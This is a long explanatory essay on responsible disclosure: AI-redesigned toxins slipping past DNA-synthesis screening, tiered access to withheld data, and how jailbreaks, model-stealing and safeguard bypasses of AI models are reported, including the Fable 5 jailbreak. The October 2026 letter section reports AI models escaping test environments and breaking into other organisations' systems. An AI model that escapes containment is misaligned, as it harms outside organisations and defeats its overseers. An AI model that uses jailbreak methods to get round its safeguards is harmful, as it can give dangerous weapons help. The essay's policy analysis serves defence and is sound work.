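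### Testing the companies that make DNA

Researchers who design a protein on a computer usually order the DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company. These companies vet their customers and use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that the screening software would miss it.

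The researchers started with one toxin. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that they sent redesigned versions to four synthesis companies and that nearly all the potentially harmful ones passed the screening. At the workshop that October, they met Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council, who was holding a copy of their paper and told them they probably didn't want to distribute it.

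This was advice rather than an order, and the researchers kept the work private. They shared the paper with a few trusted contacts and formed a response team modelled on those that handle software flaws, as Horvitz explained on a Microsoft Research podcast. Wittmann said that all the major screening systems had a fix within a week or two.

A fix for one toxin might not work for others, so the team expanded the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports more than 75,000 redesigned versions. The team assessed them by computer, predicting each version's shape and scoring both their confidence in the prediction and the shape's similarity to the original. Versions that scored well on both were the most likely to remain harmful, so the screening software most needed to catch those.

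Before the update, screening tools varied widely in their results, and some flagged almost none of these high-scoring versions. The updated tools flagged more but still missed a small fraction. Even a small fraction matters when software can generate so many versions, since 1% of 75,000 would be 750. But an attacker would have to know which versions the tools missed, and some of those might not work as toxins at all, because the redesigned proteins, like the 40,000 molecules, were only predicted to be dangerous.

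### Ten months of private work

The team worked confidentially for ten months. Around July 2024, it told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium about the weakness and where to get the updated software. The consortium is an industry group that now has more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries. Its chair, James Diggans, who helped run the study, said the members were grateful and were reassured that the team had kept the weakness quiet until it knew what to do about it.

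Ten months is more than three times Project Zero's usual deadline for software makers. The delay is easier to defend because the main screening systems received their first fix early, and the extra time went into testing it on more proteins. But synthesis companies outside the original group that were using unpatched software could not protect themselves during the delay, because they didn't know about the weakness.

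When Poste and Gillum criticised the paper on hacking laboratories' air-pressure systems, they asked whether laboratories and hospitals would adopt its proposed fix before somebody exploited the flaw. Wittmann and his colleagues could deal with that problem before publishing because they knew which companies had to act and those companies already met in one consortium. Urbina and his colleagues had no comparable group to approach.

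The fix will need to be replaced regularly. Diggans said in October 2025 that the AI tools in the study were already two years old, and he wanted someone to repeat the test about every six months. Experts commenting for the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with scientists' reactions to new research, welcomed the early discovery of the problem. They also expected a harder problem to follow, that of predicting whether a newly designed protein will be dangerous when it isn't a version of a known toxin.

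### Deciding what to publish

The team spent far longer deciding what to publish than fixing the software. Wittmann recalled that they wrote their first paper within a month, expanded it within two, and then spent one and a half to nearly two years working out what to include and how to release it.

The researchers consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Horvitz writes in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that some urged full transparency so that other scientists could reproduce the work and build on it, while some urged restraint. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, heard some people argue that scientists should never share such information and others argue that nobody could build defences without it.

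The team released a preprint in December 2024 that left out a lot of information. They explained why they had withheld the sensitive parts when they submitted the manuscript to *Science*, but the peer reviewers asked for some of them. The team then reconsidered each kind of information, asking whether publishing it would change the risk at all. This is a better test than asking whether information is dangerous in itself, since much of the information was already easy to obtain. According to Alexanian, the final paper, published in October 2025, restored a lot of what the preprint had omitted.

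*Science* accepted a scheme of managed access for the remaining material. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to handle an information hazard. *Nature*'s editors had ruled out sharing key details with selected readers after the bird flu dispute, so this was a change in what a journal would accept. It was also a fairly easy case because the authors wanted to withhold the material, and nobody had to decide what to do about an author who refused to withhold something. The reviewers had pushed for more disclosure.

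### How IBBIS controls access

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation, holds the withheld material and runs the scheme. Alexanian, who is its technical lead, described three tiers:

| Tier | Material | Reason to restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The redesigned protein sequences | Saves someone the work of producing them |
| 2 | The sequences, with a record of whether the screening software flagged each one | Shows which designs the software missed |
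| 3 | The code for the whole process | Lets someone repeat or extend the work without rebuilding it |

Applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use of the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Alexanian said that most people with a recognisable institution and a reason for wanting the data should be able to get it, and that someone without an institution could explain why they had none. IBBIS borrowed much of the process from the checks that synthesis companies already run on their customers. It assumed that most applicants are legitimate, so it designed the process around reasons to turn people away.

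Successful applicants sign a usage agreement that is tailored to the material and includes non-disclosure terms. The original authors chose to limit what they published, but everyone who receives the data is bound by contract. IBBIS could presumably revoke access for someone who passed the data on, and perhaps sue, but neither would make the material private again.

The authors gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing and distributing the material and running the scheme permanently. They took the idea from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, which has an endowment meant to last as long as the university. If the scheme instead relied on grants that had to be renewed every few years, dangerous files might be left with nobody responsible for them. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation will take responsibility for the material.

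The scheme also allows the material to be declassified, or released to the public, when the risk has fallen. Horvitz does not give a date or say how to measure the risk. Better screening could justify releasing the sequences, but companies that don't screen their orders would remain a risk however good the software became. Without a fixed review date, a committee could easily leave the material restricted, because it could be blamed for an attack if it releases the material too early, and hardly anyone will notice if it does so too late. Navaie's proposal handles this better by requiring a review date with every decision to withhold.

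### Reproducibility and appeals

Partial publication can make a paper less convincing as well as harder to replicate. Alexanian said that biologists who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design were excited by the preprint because it contained so much concrete data. Some had read other papers on biosecurity and AI that gave very little evidence of the dangers they described, often, she thought, because the researchers worried about information hazards.

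Managed access eases this problem. Qualified sceptics can apply for the data behind Wittmann's study, though Urbina's paper had no comparable scheme. Applicants still have to disclose their plans, wait for the committee and sign an agreement before they can check anything. If they find an error, the non-disclosure terms may limit how much evidence they can publish. Other readers would then have to trust them or apply for access themselves.

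IBBIS gives anyone it refuses a list of reasons, and they can reply if they think the reasons are wrong. This is more than most journals offer, but it is a request to reconsider, not an independent appeal. Neither Horvitz nor Alexanian mentions a second committee that could overrule the first, like the one Navaie proposed.

Independence matters because IBBIS has a stake in the study's findings. Its technical lead co-wrote the paper, and the project's co-leader works for Microsoft. A critic who wants to show that the study exaggerated the danger, or that the updated screening works less well than the paper reports, has to ask IBBIS for access. There is no sign that IBBIS would refuse such a critic, and giving reasons makes an unfair refusal easier to expose. An outside appeal would still be worth adding, particularly if IBBIS takes on data from other groups, which Alexanian said it was already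 discussing.

Withholding data can also slow work on defences. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* suggests that the Californian researchers who withheld a toxin's genetic sequence in 2013 may have increased the risk. Laboratories can test existing antitoxins against a new toxin sooner if they have its sequence. IBBIS can send the material it holds to the people who build defences, but it has to find out who they are and process their requests quickly.

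### Withholding what others can reproduce

Wittmann and his colleagues built their process from open-source tools, so another capable team could probably build something similar. Alexanian acknowledged this and argued only that giving someone the finished sequences or code might be easier for them than having to set up the tools themselves.

The restriction therefore mainly hinders people in what Shevlane and Dafoe called the "Goldilocks zone", who could use the finished material but couldn't produce it. It is unclear how many such people exist, and the number who lack only the computing skill will shrink as AI tools become easier to use. The record of which designs passed the screening is harder to reproduce, because an outsider would need access to the screening software as well as the AI tools. It also loses value each time the companies update that software. The second tier is thus probably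 the best justified of the three, and could be the first IBBIS is able to release.

Urbina's omissions look weaker by the same standard. The software needed no rare equipment, the idea was public and there was no update to make old results obsolete. People are protected mostly because those molecules are difficult to make and use. Proteins have a similar physical barrier, since a design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes the protein. Alexanian therefore thinks that safeguards at the point of production could greatly reduce the risk as one of several layers of defence.

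### Leaving hazardous data out of AI models

Developers can also withhold hazardous information from the model itself. Evo's developers removed harmful viral data before training the model, which is designed for biology. But CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports that users could undo this exclusion after the model's release. It also reports that Evo is one of only a handful of biological design tools with any safeguard of this kind. Developers who give away a trained model can't control what users later add to it, so excluding data works only while users can't easily get it elsewhere.

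Removing sensitive data can fail even when nobody puts it back. In *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, Campbell, Herington and White (2026) removed sensitive chemicals from a dataset and found that machine-learning models could still make predictions about them by extrapolating from the chemicals that remained. Adding errors to the data on sensitive chemicals worked better, and made predictions about them less accurate in both model types tested. But honest toxicologists would also get worse predictions, so they would need access to the accurate data, and someone would again have to decide who gets it.

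Several organisations proposed answers in 2026. Carter's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation, proposed that developers match access to a tool's risk. Jaime Yassif, also writing for NTI, said the next steps were to define the risk tiers clearly and build a platform to demonstrate how access would work. The proposal therefore still needed work before developers could follow it as a rule.

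Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposed a managed-access framework for American biological data, including data on pathogens. He wanted the data to be useful as well as secure, because researchers can't easily combine data that different institutions store separately and in incompatible formats. Graded access could lead to more sharing of data that is currently inaccessible.

Some graded access already exists. Biohub, which offers biological AI models and tools online, requires users to apply before working with restricted keywords or sequences. According to its *Request for Research Access* form, a review may take up to 30 days. That wait is tolerable for most research but would be long for a laboratory responding to an outbreak.

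## Reporting jailbreaks and other flaws in AI models

Developers who leave hazardous information in a model rely on safeguards to stop users from getting it. Researchers who find a way past those safeguards could use coordinated disclosure, as software researchers do. That works only if the developer accepts the report and can fix the flaw, and neither is certain for jailbreaks.

### How jailbreaks differ from software bugs

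A programmer can often remove a software bug completely by changing a few lines of code. A developer who learns of a jailbreak can train the model to refuse it or add a filter that catches it, but a slightly different input may still work. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave (2026), who test AI safeguards, write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. But they also report that one of the two researchers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Publishing a jailbreak after it has been fixed is therefore riskier than publishing most fixed software bugs, because it may help attackers find a variation that still works.

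Some jailbreaks work on models from several companies. A researcher who tells one company, waits for its fix and then publishes may expose the users of every other affected model. If a developer has released a model's weights (its trained parameters) for anyone to download, it can't recall or repair the downloaded copies, so researchers can't wait for those copies to be fixed before publishing.

Companies and researchers also disagree about how serious a jailbreak is. Anyone can see the harm in a bug that exposes customers' passwords, but only a specialist can tell whether a model's answer about a pathogen would help someone make a weapon.

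These differences don't apply to every flaw in an AI product. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) point out in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* that a company should pay to fix a flaw that leaks customers' data, whether the cause is a language model or an ordinary database.

### The first embargoes

By 2023, AI researchers were using the software embargo too. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues showed that they could make ChatGPT reproduce text memorised from its training data. They gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing, the same period that Project Zero usually allows. They also generated text from 17 other models, some of them open. The embargo gave OpenAI time to change ChatGPT, but it could not protect copies of open models that people had already downloaded.

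Several of the same researchers took more precautions the following year, when they found a way to copy part of a commercial model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) write in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that they worked with the makers of all affected products to put protections in place before publishing. They also sent advance copies to every company that might be affected, including those whose models they couldn't confirm were vulnerable. They defended publication partly by noting that another team had independently found the same flaw, so attackers probably could too.

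Both were fairly easy cases for an embargo because OpenAI and the other companies ran the models on their own servers and had selfish reasons to want a fix. Memorised text can include personal information, and a copied model is lost intellectual property. A company has less to lose directly from a jailbreak that helps a stranger make a weapon.

### What AI vendors accept

Piao and colleagues examined which flaws companies say they accept reports about. They identified 264 AI vendors from product lists published by Gartner, a market research company. For each vendor, they looked for a disclosure policy in standard security files, on the main bug bounty platforms and through web searches, then checked the vendor's own website.

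Researchers found no public channel for reporting flaws, not even an email address, at 96 (36%) of the vendors they examined. This figure doesn't measure how many vendors ignore reports, and some of the 96 may test their products privately. About a quarter of the 96 published some other security information, and two may have gone out of business. The researchers may also have missed a few channels, but anyone trying to report a flaw would probably have missed them too.

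Only 8% of the vendors that provide models had no channel, compared with 68% of those selling data science and machine-learning platforms. The 36% figure is therefore also a poor guide to the companies whose models people most want to jailbreak.

A vendor can have a channel and still refuse reports of jailbreaks. Only 48 of the 264 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws at all. Piao and colleagues counted how often these vendors' policies accepted or excluded each type:

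| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in text a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (stating falsehoods) | 1 | 6 |

Companies were most willing to accept reports of flaws that threaten their customers' data or their own property. The 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks rests on just three companies, so a few policy changes since the researchers stopped collecting data in August 2025 could have altered it considerably.

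Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with about 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and with papers from four security conferences. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. Academic priorities were closer to the vendors', with more than half of the papers covering technical attacks on models, such as copying them or corrupting their training data.

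This mismatch is partly due to where the data came from. Journalists are more likely to write about a chatbot's offensive answer than about a flaw that a company quietly fixed, and security conferences attract papers on security. The number of incidents is also a poor guide to danger, because a jailbreak that helped someone make a chemical weapon would count as only one incident.

Vendors were slower than academics to address some attacks. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the study explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Some vendors may have accepted them earlier under general terms, but researchers could not have known that from reading the policies.

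### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

Google's policy, as Piao and colleagues quote it, excludes jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and because fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". OpenAI's policy similarly describes problems with a model's behaviour as unsuited to bug bounties because the company can't fix them directly. Meta mentions problems that nobody can consistently reproduce, and Amazon mentions those with no clear effect on security.

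Google's first reason makes sense in ordinary security, where the usual worry is that an attacker will get into somebody else's account. It also applies when a user tricks a chatbot into swearing, but it doesn't apply when a user obtains instructions for a weapon, because the people at risk are outside the session.

The second reason is better, but it mainly counts against paying for jailbreaks. A company that paid for each one might keep buying small variations of the same weakness, but it could still accept reports without paying and use them to improve its safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's claim that fixes need long-term work across several disciplines, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given only a few examples.

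Google asks users to report such problems through its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found that they could mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a legal complaint form. Neither let them explain how a jailbreak worked, and Google did not promise to act on either.

Google does better in other accounts. Piao and colleagues rank it among the nine most supportive vendors, partly because it has a separate programme for reporting abuse risks. The accounts are compatible, since a company can welcome many kinds of AI report and still lack a suitable channel for reporting a universal jailbreak.

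Some companies offer an email address for reporting problems with their models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used the one at SpaceXAI, then called xAI, to report a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from responding, because a written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. An understaffed safety team could also explain the lack of a response, and one unanswered email isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

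### Bug bounties and their NDAs

OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties for jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, be accepted and sign an NDA. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's express consent. OpenAI's terms cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

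A researcher who withholds a jailbreak out of professional ethics can reconsider if the company does nothing about it. Under a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), the company decides whether the researcher may ever publish, and it can sue if they publish without permission. The researcher's only voluntary decision is to sign, usually before knowing what they will find. The NDA also removes the deadline that coordinated disclosure uses to put pressure on the company.

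Some of this secrecy is justified, since the exact wording of a jailbreak could help attackers even after a fix. But disclosing only that researchers defeated a model's safeguards in March and that the company took four months to respond would help an attacker very little. If an NDA forbids even that, it protects the company's reputation and keeps customers and governments from learning how reliable the safeguards are.

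An NDA can leave the public less safe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the terms don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. The first company could fix its own model while the second company's users remain exposed.

The contracts also bind only the people who sign them, who are probably more careful than those who refuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X instead. After OpenAI announced a biological-weapons bounty for GPT-5.5, one commenter on the technology forum Hacker News wrote that the work matched their interests but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they might not get paid.

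Anthropic has shown it can do without an NDA in at least one dangerous field. Its reporting scheme for cyber jailbreaks, which followed the US government's intervention over Claude Fable 5, lets researchers warn other affected companies and publish once they have agreed on the timing. Biological and chemical jailbreaks may call for more secrecy about the model's answers, since fixing the model can't take back a weapon recipe someone already has, but that doesn't justify keeping the jailbreak's existence secret forever.

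### Who grades the jailbreak

Companies also decide how severe a reported jailbreak is, often by criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that they have an incentive to understate the problem, because they like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several leading developers. He and Barton-Cooper report that, despite FAR.AI's contacts with them, companies dispute how severe a flaw is, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act on a finding.

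Their account relies heavily on their own experience, and people who find jailbreaks have an incentive to consider them severe. This is a reason to distrust both sides' severity ratings and let someone else decide. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their criteria in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them. A researcher could appeal to an independent expert, and a company that overruled the expert would need its leadership's approval and have to include the decision in published statistics.

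The proposed bounty programmes would keep non-disclosure agreements for full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected companies about the flaw. The programmes would run all year and cover many kinds of harm, whereas some current bounties last a month or two and cover only one product or type of attack.

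In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would check the identity of people submitting jailbreaks, grade their reports against a common standard, and tell every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the researcher publish with credit, would pay a bounty from company contributions, and would release figures on how often jailbreaks occurred and how long fixes took.

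The clearinghouse could restore some of the pressure that NDAs remove. It could embarrass a company by reporting that the company had left a severe jailbreak unfixed, without publishing the jailbreak itself. But it would depend on the companies for money and cooperation, and a collection of unfixed jailbreaks would be an obvious target for thieves.

Companies may already share some information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement, because outsiders can't tell.

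### Transluce's disclosure policy

Evaluators can also set their own terms without waiting for companies to agree. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, did this in a detailed *Responsible Disclosure Policy* dated 27 August 2026. It wants to warn developers before publication where this would reduce harm, while staying free to publish its research and hold developers accountable.

The policy divides flaws into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability must be clearly defined, widely agreed to be undesirable, usable by malicious people to do concrete harm in the near term, and fixable by a specific change the developer could feasibly make. Transluce puts ordinary cybersecurity flaws in this class, along with a small minority of weaknesses in AI safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. It treats most other problems, including flattery, manipulation and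 harm to users' mental health, as behavioural flaws.

The requirement for a feasible fix is hard to apply to universal jailbreaks if, as Google maintains, nobody can fully prevent jailbreaks. Transluce presumably means that the developer can block the particular jailbreak that Transluce reports. A developer would gain little by insisting that the flaw was unfixable, because Transluce would then have less reason to give the developer advance notice.

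Transluce will generally tell the developer about a security vulnerability first. If the system is publicly available, it will generally publish within 60 days, compared with 45 for CERT/CC and 90 for Project Zero. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. It may also tell other developers whose systems could have the same weakness.

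Transluce decides case by case whether to publish behavioural flaws and whether to warn the developer. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the notice period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. If a chatbot encourages users' delusions, for example, early publication could help people choose a safer product and would hardly help an attacker.

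Transluce also allows itself several exceptions. Under the information-hazard exception, it may withhold material that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that would help someone make a biological weapon. It mentions open-weight models because their developers may be unable to patch them. It may give the developer more detail than it gives the public.

The exception is sensible, but Transluce decides by itself when to apply it, without the later review or the appeal that Navaie proposed. Transluce could adopt both without any company's permission.

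Transluce may also hold back some attack inputs so it can later check whether a developer has fixed the broader problem or just trained its model on the known examples. A separate exception lets Transluce remove sensitive personal information.

Transluce doesn't promise advance notice to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This is a non-legal sanction against companies, whereas most sanctions in research fall on the researcher. A company that threatens evaluators could learn about a flaw only when it becomes public. But its users would learn at the same time as attackers, so Transluce would have to consider whether punishing the company was worth the risk to users. The wording leaves room for this decision, since Transluce "may" withhold notice but doesn't have to.

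The weakest part of the policy is its exception for binding agreements. Developers sometimes give evaluators special access under an NDA, which may prevent Transluce from following its own rules. Transluce promises to follow the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows. But a company could avoid the 60-day norm by making silence a condition of access, unless evaluators collectively refused that condition.

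### A common standard for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI systems, has begun to set common rules through its AEF-1 standard, which requires evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find in independent evaluations. Transluce wrote its policy to meet this requirement. The event page for the forum's launch lists speakers from several evaluators, including the research organisation METR.

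SecureBio, which tests whether models could help with biological threats, helped develop AEF-1 and has described how it applies the standard. It shows developers its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information, but they may not remove results for being unfavourable. SecureBio decides what hazardous material to withhold by using an outside list or by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. It also tells readers whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions.

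That last practice would be useful in any policy on hazardous findings. Readers can't judge the missing material, but they can find out whether the argument depends on it. Consulting outsiders also makes it harder for an evaluator to hide an inconvenient result by calling it hazardous.

These rules bind the evaluators that have adopted them, including some of the organisations developers most often invite to test models. They don't cover independent researchers who find jailbreaks.

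### Safe harbour for researchers

Looking for jailbreaks usually violates a company's terms of use, so a researcher who reports one without a safe harbour risks a lawsuit or a closed account. Longpre and Appel (2025) called on AI developers to offer this protection in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Their article introduces *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 experts in machine learning, law, security and other fields. The paper identifies three obstacles to fixing AI flaws: the field has no culture of reporting them, few systems for doing so and no legal protection for outside evaluators.

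Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of disclosure policies that mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18% of those that didn't. But a safe harbour normally covers only work within a programme's scope. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that it may not protect someone who reports a jailbreak to a company that excludes jailbreaks from that scope, even if the company's policy looks generous.

### One report for many companies

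Longpre and his colleagues also wanted to address flaws that affect several companies. Myers reported in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that they planned a website for standardised reports and were discussing a trial of a Disclosure Coordination Center. Longpre told him that the framework had to become "common and accepted practice".

The website became FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system. To design it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53, and a researcher warning several organisations had to enter much of the same information on each form. The team found little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models might have had the same flaw.

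FLARE-AI first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, FLARE-AI directs the person to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the material, because possessing it can be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are required, but a detailed report can have up to 30.

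The person reporting a flaw can download the finished report without FLARE-AI storing a copy, or choose developers, government agencies and public databases to receive it. This gives the person more control than a bounty under an NDA, since no single company can keep the report from its rivals.

Sending a report widely also increases the chance of a leak, which is why Project Zero usually avoids doing so. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking the report, the risk would be about 5% with five recipients and 21% with 24. A jailbreak that affects only one company's model should probably be reported only to that company, but if it affects six companies, telling all six is worth the added risk.

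Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of flaws would attract attackers, which is partly why FLARE-AI doesn't keep reports. Attackers therefore have less to steal from it than from a full clearinghouse, but it also can't grade a jailbreak or negotiate an embargo. It can, however, pass reports to CERT/CC, which is based at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). CMU says its experts will review them and arrange disclosure with affected companies where warranted.

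*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced FLARE-AI's release on 1 July. The tool was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports. Its developers had improved the form by watching security researchers use early versions, but had not yet measured whether it led to more reports or faster fixes.

### What the British agencies advised

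In September 2025, two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), cautiously supported public reporting programmes. Their joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, discusses adapting software vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. Professional Security reports that the two bodies drew partly on AISI's experience of helping to run and judge a competition to break AI agents.

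According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies thought bounties could help keep safeguards effective after a model's release and encourage responsible disclosure. They recommended that developers define a clear scope and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that a programme didn't automatically make a model safer.

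The agencies wanted developers to review their own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses they found before inviting outsiders to look for more. This is good advice for a company about to offer bounties, which could otherwise pay outsiders to find problems it already knew about. But it doesn't justify giving outsiders no way to report flaws, because attackers won't wait for the internal review to finish, and even a small company can monitor an email address.

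The agencies left open how public the programmes should be, how to judge a jailbreak's severity and how to handle one that works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still writing about the same problems eleven months later.

A new European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, may reduce the number of companies with no disclosure policy. The bug bounty company HackerOne reports in *Europe's New AI Security Standard* that it requires organisations that develop or operate AI systems to publish a clear policy. The standard isn't itself law, but HackerOne, which sells services in this area, expects it to influence regulators and buyers. A company could still publish a clear policy that excludes jailbreaks.

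### The October 2026 letter

In October 2026, hundreds of scientists asked AI companies to disclose cases in which AI models escape poorly isolated environments and break into other organisations' systems. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) responded to incidents of this kind. One copy lists 420 signatories, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Dan Boneh.

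The signatories recommended that organisations working with models capable of cyberattacks adopt much stronger containment, and initially disconnect those models from the internet. They also proposed an international body to set standards and record containment failures. Organisations would have to report these failures to the body, which would eventually publish them so that researchers could learn from them and hold organisations accountable.

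An outside researcher who finds a jailbreak can decide whether to publish it. But when a model escapes from a company's test environment, the company may hold most of the evidence, and outsiders may never hear about the incident unless the company or the victim discloses it. In these cases, a company staying silent is a greater risk to the public than a researcher publishing too soon.

The Linux Foundation had published a draft scheme for sharing information about AI incidents two months earlier. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that organisations would confidentially submit details of security incidents, misbehaving AI agents and near misses. An industry alliance would analyse the submissions, notify those affected and recommend improvements. Confidentiality could encourage companies to report embarrassing failures, but it would not by itself give the public the accountability the scientists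 wanted.

Delaying publication could serve both purposes if it gave companies time to fix their containment before outsiders read about its weaknesses. The letter doesn't specify how long the delay should be, who could extend it or what would happen to a company that failed to report.

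## The Mythos models and the government order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them. Anthropic decided not to release it to the public. In June it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards against such use. Researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic privately, in line with coordinated disclosure. Amazon's chief executive also told US officials, and the next day the government issued an order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 for everyone.

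### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that no company, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Anthropic expected other companies to build equally capable models soon. It therefore gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme, Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the programme began with 12 American technology and financial companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, and that Anthropic then added about 40 more in consultation with US security agencies.

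OpenAI had also chosen who saw the larger versions of GPT-2 early, but its partners were academics studying the model. Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview to protect their own products, which gave them an advantage over companies that had to wait. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* describes two months of criticism that 40 to 50 organisations had this head start.

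At first, partners also had to keep their findings inside the programme. A partner that found a flaw in widely shared code could tell Anthropic, but not the other companies that used the code. In May Anthropic changed the terms so that partners could share findings with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure norms. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the new terms also let partners disclose that they were in the programme. The Next Web pointed out that outsiders still couldn't use the model. The original secrecy rule was harder to defend than this limited access, because it could leave people exposed to a flaw that somebody had already found.

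The US government had its own objections to Anthropic's choices. Herrera and Nolan write that officials approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas. They cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 others. The newspaper also reported that officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China. An unnamed source close to Anthropic said that it quickly complied when the government asked it to cut off a telecommunications company.

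Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) mentions that outsiders gained unauthorised access to the restricted model in April by using information from a data breach.

### How Anthropic reported the flaws

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. In April, Anthropic said it would be irresponsible to publish details of the flaws it had found because over 99% of them were still unfixed.

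The model first lists possible flaws. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic sends other reports directly, without this check, including when maintainers ask for them. Under the policy it followed in 2026, it aimed to publish 90 days after reporting a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix if that came sooner.

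| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The November figures come from a public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains, and Lang quoted its May totals for reports and fixes. The share of flaws fixed doubled in just over five months but was still low. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without announcing it, and others had only recently received their reports. But Anthropic acknowledged in May that its reports were adding to the load on an already overloaded system. A serious flaw took an average of two weeks to fix, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

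Anthropic therefore holds a growing stock of unreported flaws. In May it had 827 confirmed serious flaws still to report. The delay protects maintainers from more work than they can handle, but it leaves their users exposed if anyone else finds the same flaws.

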